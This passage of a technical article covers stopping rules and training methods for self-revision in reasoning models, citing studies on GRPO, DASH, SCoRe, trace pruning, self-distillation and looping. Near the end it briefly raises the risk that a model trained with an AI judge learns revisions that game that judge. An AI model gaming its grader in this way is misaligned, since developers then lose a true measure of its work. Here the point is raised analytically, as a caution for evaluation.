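|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 | 0.6 | +4.2 | $1.90 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.8 | +1.6 | $5.00 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.9 | +0.3 | $26.67 |
| 95% | 0.6 | 0.95 | −0.35 | never |

Above about 92%, the check does more harm than good even if we ignore the tokens it uses, but at 60% it is well worth running. This fits the finding that prompted second looks helped a small model more when it was uncertain, and it suggests that developers should decide which answers to recheck before working on the wording of the prompt. The rates have to come from a sample of traces by the same model on similar questions. They probably differ between confident and doubtful answers, so a careful developer would measure them separately for each group.

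Many systems estimate either the chance that the current answer is right or the chance that the trace will end right, but not both. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending right. The model should stop on the trace whose current answer has a 75% chance of being right, and continue on the one where that chance is 25%. *OS-Pruner* (2026) points out that two unfinished traces can be equally likely to be right now, yet only one may have a promising continuation. Its stopping rule therefore compares the value of stopping with the value of the best continuation, and applies a penalty for each token.

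A rule that looks only at the current answer can go badly wrong after a misleading hint, because that answer becomes unreliable just when further reasoning is most useful. At 90 points where the small distilled model had a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence that claimed an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was correct only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer right after the hint, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, almost as often as without the hint.

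The rule also has to account for the value of reasoning beyond the next paragraph. A second calculation may expose a mistake, but only once it is complete, so a program that requires every step to raise the chance of a right answer would stop partway through.

### The case for persistence

On the hardest problems, the model may have no answer at all. Stopping is then certain to fail, and *s* drops out of the calculation because there is no answer to spoil. Even a small chance of success can justify a very long search if the result is valuable.

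A striking example is OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. It states that if no single line holds two parts of a graph together, there is a collection of closed loops that uses every line exactly twice. For a triangle, the collection can be the triangle itself, counted twice. Mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture since the 1970s. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with a prompt that told it to spend "at least 8 hours" before considering giving up, and not to dismiss the problem merely because it was unsolved.

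The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Howlett that most of the prompt served to make the model put in enough effort. The proof is short and mainly combines known methods. Sutherland suspects that other "hard" problems have fairly easy solutions that people stopped looking for. On problems like that, a model's early judgement that the task is hopeless can be wrong, and a rule that stops at the first sign of failure would stop the model before it found the solution.

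The example is much weaker evidence about the instruction itself. OpenAI published the full text in *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*, but no matching runs without the encouragement. The prompt also allowed up to 64 agents to work in parallel and, according to Spencer in *AI solves 50 year old maths problem in one hour*, asked them for genuinely different mathematical angles and barred them from searching for existing attempts. The run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, so the model didn't follow the instruction literally, although 64 agents together can do many hours of work in that time. The success could have come from persistence, variety or more computation.

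A finished proof also doesn't show which revisions mattered. It leaves out the abandoned branches, and one success isn't enough to measure how much any change of approach contributed. Measuring that would require resampling from the agents' traces.

Successes alone are also a poor guide to cost. When OpenAI later announced ten proofs of long-standing problems, each for less than $2,000 at Sol's token prices, Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many problems the same effort failed to solve. A proof costs up to $2,000 if every attempt succeeded, but up to $20,000 if only one in ten did. Either may be cheap for an important theorem, but setting a stopping rule requires counting the failures too.

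### Tasks where a long trace is a handicap

A model can persist without writing one very long trace, and in *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) give a reason to avoid such traces on some tasks. They built 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and fine-tuned language models to judge whether each statement is true. Some models learned to write a proof before answering, and others learned to answer directly. All of them were trained on statements with shorter proofs, then tested on statements that needed longer ones.

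The results depended on the task's breadth and depth. A broad task has many different statements of a given size, and a deep one needs many steps per statement. Writing a proof helped on broad, shallow tasks. On narrow, deep tasks, the models that answered directly did better, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on statements about the pigeonhole principle.

The models that wrote long proofs often failed to finish them but made fewer ordinary errors of judgement, so the long proofs had not made them worse at logic in general. Their training proofs included the dead ends of a systematic search, which provided plenty of examples of backtracking. These examples didn't prevent the failures once a problem needed a longer trace than those in the training data.

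The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, offers the explanation that long traces dilute the information the model needs for its answer. The supporting theory concerns a much simpler task and a one-layer model. Doubling that model's width let it handle tasks twice as deep when it answered directly, but only about 1.4 times as deep when it wrote a trace. Tong and colleagues warn that the cause may be different in the larger models, where failure to finish was the more obvious problem.

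The experiment suggests comparing the reasoning length a problem needs with the lengths seen in training before adding another "Wait". If the problem needs more than that, making several shorter attempts or dividing the problem into parts may use the tokens better than extending one trace. The experiment doesn't show that R1 or GPT-5.6 Sol should skip its reasoning. The experiment's models learned by copying fixed proofs, while reasoning models learn through reinforcement which traces work, and a true-or-false question is unusually easy to answer without working it out.

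### Signals, actions and typical failures

| Signal during generation | Reasonable action | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The trace finishes on its own well within its budget | Accept the answer unless mistakes are expensive | On hard questions, few traces finish early, so the signal rarely appears |
| Several forced answers in a row agree | Consider stopping if a wrong answer costs little | The model has settled on a wrong answer that later work would have changed |
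| A routine recheck begins, and similar ones rarely found errors | Skip this check and let the trace continue | The skipped check was the one that would have caught the mistake |
| A finished answer has a low estimated chance of being right | Prompt a second look or make a fresh attempt | The model lacks the knowledge or method, and only the trace gets longer |
| A finished answer is very likely right | Stop | The estimate comes from easier questions and is too high on these |
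| Confidence drops suddenly in the middle of a trace | Let the model resolve the doubt before asking for an answer | The program stops at once and records a temporary mistake |
| The model wants to switch soon after starting an approach | Discourage the switch briefly | The approach was already dead, and the penalty prolongs it |
| There is no answer yet, but a solution would be valuable and checkable | Continue, preferably with varied attempts in parallel | Nobody counts the failed runs, so the search looks cheaper than it is |
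| The trace is much longer than those in training | Split the problem or restart from an earlier point | The trace never finishes, or the restart discards sound work |

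## Training models to revise usefully

The rules for stopping or continuing correct for the model's habits without changing them. Training can change those habits, but the usual reward depends only on the final answer, so it gives little guidance about which revisions to keep.

### What a reward for the final answer teaches

GRPO scores whole attempts, so the credit a revision gets depends on the attempts it appears in. If 8 of a model's 16 attempts at a question are right, each right attempt scores +1 and each wrong one −1.

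| What happens in the attempt | Right | Wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slip, then a recheck that changes nothing | 6 | 0 | +1 |
| An early slip, then a correction | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| An early slip and no correction | 0 | 6 | −1 |

The useless recheck gets the highest score, while the correction, which raised the chance of recovery from zero to one half, scores 0. In the long run, though, the effect of training depends on the difference between the scores of the options at the same point. After a slip, correcting scores 0 and carrying on scores −1, so correcting should become more common. After a right answer, rechecking and stopping both score +1, so the reward does not discourage rechecking. With only 16 attempts per question, chance can make rechecking more or less common.

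*Credit assignment* is the task of working out which steps deserve the credit. Most of the remedies below are attempts to do it better.

### The habits a model starts with

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least some of the time. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by giving two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on the number game Countdown. Both started with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked far more often than Llama.

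The group tested whether those habits made the difference by fine-tuning Llama on sample solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet before reinforcement learning. Samples that included backtracking let Llama match or overtake Qwen. Samples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the same behaviours. Placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35%, so the extra tokens alone did not help. When the samples also included setting subgoals and working backwards from the target, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two.

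Countdown is an unusually favourable test of self-revision because it mostly involves trying combinations and dropping the ones that fail. In mathematics, Kou and colleagues recorded large gains during training in models that almost never wrote "wait". Even in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen later stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another.

A model's habits before fine-tuning also affect what it gains from copying long traces. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, fine-tuned several models on the same 800 traces, which contained "wait" an average of 77 times each. Three Qwen base models improved on AIME 2024, by a factor of up to 2.6, while other models of similar size and starting accuracy got much worse. Before fine-tuning, the models that improved already assigned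 words like "Wait" a reasonable probability where the traces used them. Eight hundred examples can't teach much mathematics, so the group sees expressing doubt as a linguistic habit that training can quickly add or remove.

### Why reasoning models loop

At its worst, self-revision becomes an endless loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if the same 30-gram appears at least 20 times. On AIME problems at temperature 0, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 looped in 76% of its responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on traces from QwQ-32B, looped in 30%, while QwQ itself looped in only 4%. A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the researchers attribute the loops to errors in learning.

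They tested two explanations on an artificial maze. A walk begins at a start point and reaches a junction with five corridors, one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, but choosing the right corridor is hard. A model that can't tell the corridors apart fits the examples best by dividing the 0.7 equally, which gives each corridor 0.14. Jumping back keeps its full 0.3. At temperature 0 the model therefore returns to the start again and again, although the examples moved forward more than twice as often as they went back. In general, if the easy move has probability *p* and the model confuses *n* hard ones, it will loop whenever

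*p* > (1 − *p*)/*n*.

A small transformer trained on such walks behaved much like this, reaching the goal in 5.5% of mazes at temperature 0, when guessing a corridor would have given 20%. Shorter corridors made the right choice easier to learn, and the looping nearly disappeared. In a version trained on walks that also went down wrong corridors, raising the temperature to 1 broke the loops and brought accuracy to 72%, but the model still hadn't learned which way to go, and its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

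The other explanation does not depend on a hard choice. When the training walks took corridors at random and turned back only at dead ends, the model developed slight biases towards some corridors. These biases persisted from one visit to the next, and at temperature 0 the model kept entering the same dead ends. Its accuracy was 44% at temperature 0 and about 99% at higher temperatures. Training on walks that favoured untried corridors eliminated the repeats.

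A trace from a real model shows something similar to the first explanation. On an AIME problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each word is a sorted pair. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before the final loop and had both this model and its teacher, QwQ, continue from there 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 found a key insight in 34 of QwQ's continuations and in one of the student's. The small model apparently restated the fact when it couldn't find the next step. If that is common, a penalty on repetition would reduce the restating without helping the model find that step. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that the link from mazes to real models is still loose, and a single trace can't establish it.

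### Credit for each part of a trace

*Know When to Stop*, published in July 2026, presents DASH, a method that uses the intermediate answers in a reasoning trace to decide which parts of the trace deserve credit.

1. A program finds each place where the trace states an answer and compares that answer with the correct one.
2. The text between one answer and the next forms a segment. A segment that ends at a right answer gets positive credit, and one that ends at a wrong answer gets negative credit.
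3. Repeated confirmations of a right answer earn less each time. Within a segment that leads to a wrong answer, the penalty grows to as much as three times its starting size.
4. A trace that finds the right answer and then loses it gets a partial reward, which is smaller the longer the trace continues after the loss.
5. In such a trace, the text before the first answer gets mild positive credit. If the trace never reaches a right answer, that text gets none.

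Suppose the number-base trace had reached 70, confirmed it, and then changed to 84. GRPO would penalize every token, while DASH would penalize only the tokens between the second 70 and the 84. As an odd side effect, DASH with its published settings would give the needless confirmation about ten times as much credit as the work that found 70.

The argument for DASH relies partly on comparing right and wrong traces of similar length. The researchers sorted 960 AIME 2024 traces from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model into five groups by word count. In the shortest group, the model recomputed numbers 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 times in right ones. In the next group, the rates were 9.9 and 5.2. The gap appeared in every group except the longest. The model also contradicted itself more often in wrong traces, but that difference was smaller and contradictions were rare.

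Length therefore can't fully explain the difference between right and wrong traces, but problem difficulty still could, because each group mixes traces for different problems. The recomputation count is also crude, since it includes any number that appears three or more times near an arithmetic sign, even in new work. DASH uses recomputation, contradiction and the paper's four other word-based signals only to describe the traces afterwards, and doesn't penalize any of them.

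The table gives accuracy for the Nemotron model. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by length, and the brevity bonus rewards short, correct answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with brevity bonus | 58.5 | 45.9 | 56.9 |
| GRPO with DASH | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
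| Dr. GRPO | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

DASH's average gains are small, at 0.5 points over GRPO and 1.3 over Dr. GRPO. According to the paper's conclusion, DASH has the best AIME 2025 accuracy, but plain Dr. GRPO scored 2.8 points higher. In a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model, DASH gained 4.1 points over GRPO.

Compared with Dr. GRPO, adding DASH barely changed the length of the traces but cut announced changes of approach by 41%. Remarks such as "that can't be right" became 13% more common. The researchers interpret these remarks as signs that the model detected and then corrected errors. That interpretation fits the higher average accuracy but not the result on AIME 2025, where the remarks became more common and accuracy fell.

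Segment-level credit isn't enough by itself. Without the partial reward for traces that reach a right answer and then abandon it, GRPO with DASH averaged 54.6%, below plain GRPO and even the untrained model.

### Pruning the training traces

A developer can also remove useless revision from the examples a model learns from. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* turns each trace into a graph. It deletes a review step if fewer than two later steps depend on it, directly or indirectly, or if it falls in the last tenth of the graph's depth. In 3,335 training traces, this reduced the average number of review steps from 16.8 to 4.5 and the number of tokens by 31%.

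Training then has three stages. The model first learns to imitate the pruned traces. Next, it learns to prefer those of its own correct answers that have less review and fewer tokens. Finally, it is trained using GRPO with a penalty on correct answers much longer than the shortest correct one. Across five mathematics tests, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 rose from 59.7% to 61.0% with 43% fewer tokens, and that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version rose from 46.7% to 49.9% with 36% fewer. On AIME 2024, however, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 30.8% to 26.7%.

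Pruning removed something useful from the traces. When given a complete trace and asked for the answer, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 98.95% of the time. With the pruned version it was right 93.7% of the time, so it made six times as many errors. Simply cutting traces to the same length did far worse, at 73.6%. The high accuracy with complete traces also points to a weakness in the approach. Nearly all of these traces lead to a right answer, so a late check will almost always look dispensable, and the data mostly lacks traces in which such a check would have mattered.

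As with *MetaCtrl*, a tight token limit may explain some of the accuracy gain. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scores 42.7% on AIME 2024 here but 54.8% in a study of self-distillation described below. The published comparison also adds the three stages one at a time and includes no version trained on unpruned traces, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

### Rewarding the correction itself

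An earlier approach rewards models for correcting their answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used ordinary Gemini models that answer a question, are prompted to fix any error, and answer again. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on its first attempt at MATH problems and 41.4% on its second.

Fine-tuning on examples of successful correction mostly taught the model not to spoil right answers. Training on pairs of wrong and right answers cut the spoilage rate from 30% to 7%, but raised the repair rate only from about 10% to 11%. When pairs in which both answers were right were added, the model stopped changing its answers altogether, which the paper calls *behaviour collapse*. The other obstacle is *distribution shift*, in which a model learns to correct the mistakes in its training data but not the ones it makes itself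 after training.

The SCoRe method addresses both problems by training on the model's own current attempts, in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would write, so that the model can't raise its score just by answering better the first time. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. On MATH, revising lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by about 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6 points.

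That improvement came from revision without any hint about which answers were wrong. But SCoRe trains a model to write a separate second answer when prompted, so the result doesn't show that the same reward would improve the revisions a reasoning model makes unprompted in the middle of a trace.

### When removing doubt does harm

Most doubts in a trace seem wasted. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 examine cases in which four reasoning models questioned their work although no error had been found. On average, only 24% of these doubts occurred in traces that had actually gone wrong. This might suggest that training should suppress such doubts.

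The group tried this. They told models to reason without expressing doubt, collected 800 right solutions from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 fell from 80.0% to 43.3% and the 7-billion one from 50.0% to 30.0%. With thirty problems, that is a drop from 24 right answers to 13, and from 15 to 9. An occasional false alarm is evidently a fair price for catching an error that produces no visible contradiction. (The paper also offers a proof that occasional doubt leads a model to the right answer. But the proof assumes that each expression of doubt reduces uncertainty about the answer by some minimum amount, which is the point in question.)

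That experiment had no comparison group trained on solutions with the doubt left in. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study by largely the same team, included one. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as the worked solution. The team collected two sets of 800 correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1, one written normally and the other with the solution in the prompt. On a sample of 100 problems, seeing the solution cut hesitation words from 182.5 per response to 8.8. The team then fine-tuned the model on each set.

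| Fine-tuned on | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| Answers written normally | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

Training on confident answers did the student model great damage, even though every training answer was correct. The model that wrote those answers had the solutions, so it didn't need to express doubt. The student learned the same confident style but had to solve new problems without the solutions.

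The confident answers were also shorter, at about 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000, so the missing doubt may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. To test the effect of doubt separately, the team ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", even when they appeared in correct answers. Traces became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is evidence that removing doubt lowers accuracy, but the penalty also disrupted other uses of words like "check" and "likely".

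Suppression did little harm when the task was narrow. Other researchers had found that self-distillation improved accuracy on a chemistry set with only six main types of question. In mathematics, self-distillation on at most 128 questions quickly raised scores on those questions while making responses up to eight times shorter. At 512 questions it fell behind GRPO. Performance on unfamiliar tests fell most for the models trained on the fewest questions. A developer who needs a model for one repetitive job can therefore remove far more hesitation than one who needs a model to handle new problems.

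These results are compatible with the gains from pruning. Pruning left about a quarter of the review steps in place, whereas seeing the solution removed about 95% of the hesitation words. The reinforcement learning that followed pruning could also have restored useful habits. Skipping rechecks during generation showed a similar pattern. Most were unnecessary, but suppressing the last few lowered accuracy by about two points.

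### Revision without an answer key

None of these rewards works directly for an essay or a report, which has no correct answer to compare with. Reasoning training has also done little for such tasks so far. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that turning on thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score from 20.9% to 67.3% on AIME 2025, but only from 71.2 to 71.8 out of 100 on WritingBench, a writing test. On writing tasks, the model's traces were mostly planning, with almost no checking or backtracking.

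The group used two models to create examples of revision. A writer drafts a text, and a judge scores it against a list of criteria and explains what is wrong. The writer then rephrases the criticism as its own second thoughts, with openings like "Wait, I found that...", and produces a new draft. The group keeps only revisions that raise the score. As in self-distillation, the examples draw on information the trained model won't have, but these examples keep the expressions of doubt.

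After fine-tuning on 3,000 such examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the text and the reflections. A reflection scores +1 if it identifies a real problem and proposes a sound fix, and the final text carries out that fix. If any of these conditions fails, it scores −1. The conditions closely match the stages of noticing an error, finding a better idea and adopting it.

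Fine-tuning on revision examples raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 71.8 to 80.7. Adding a reward for the text alone raised it to 82.2, and rewarding reflections as well raised it to 83.8, compared with 85.9 for GPT-5. But fine-tuning by ordinary distillation was enough to reach 78.8, so the revision examples account for about 2 of the 12 points gained and the reward for reflections for another 1.6.

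The reward counts reflections only when the text at least ties with a reference text. A losing text scores zero, but if the text's own share of the reward is less than two thirds, a text that ties but has only bad reflections scores below zero. The deeper difficulty is that a language model judges both whether a problem is real and whether the text has improved. The model being trained may learn to make revisions that this judge scores highly, so the fairest test would be to have human readers compare drafts from before and after revision without knowing which is which.

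### Checking that revision improved

A model may score higher after training without having become better at revision. Suppose a model gets 60% of its first answers right, then repairs 10% of the wrong ones and makes 2% of the right ones wrong, for a final accuracy of 62.8%. If training raises first-answer accuracy to 70% and leaves the other two rates unchanged, final accuracy rises to 71.6%, a gain of almost nine points with no improvement in revision. If training instead doubles the repair rate, revision does improve, but final accuracy rises only to 66.8%.

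Even the repair rate can mislead, because a model with better first answers has fewer and probably harder mistakes left to repair. Having the old and new versions revise the same drafts, including correct ones, tests both on the same errors. Developers should report those results alongside each model's results on its own drafts, because the two can disagree. Kumar and colleagues found that, as they fine-tuned a model on corrections, it got steadily better at correcting the original model's drafts but much worse at correcting its own. The likely causes of such a disagreement are harder remaining errors or a skill that doesn't transfer to the model's own mistakes.

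Comparing both versions of the model on shared drafts doesn't capture revisions made before the first answer. To test those, both versions can continue the same unfinished traces, some sound and some containing a real mistake. This shows how often each version recovers from the mistakes and how often it abandons sound work. Resampling from the same point with and without a revision then shows whether the revisions themselves help.

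To rule out an effect of length alone, the comparison needs a generous token limit, a separate count of unfinished traces, and a control model trained with a simple reward for brevity. If the control does as well, the more elaborate method has probably only taught the model to write less. The test should also include kinds of problems that the training didn't cover, because the models that had lost their hesitation failed on those.
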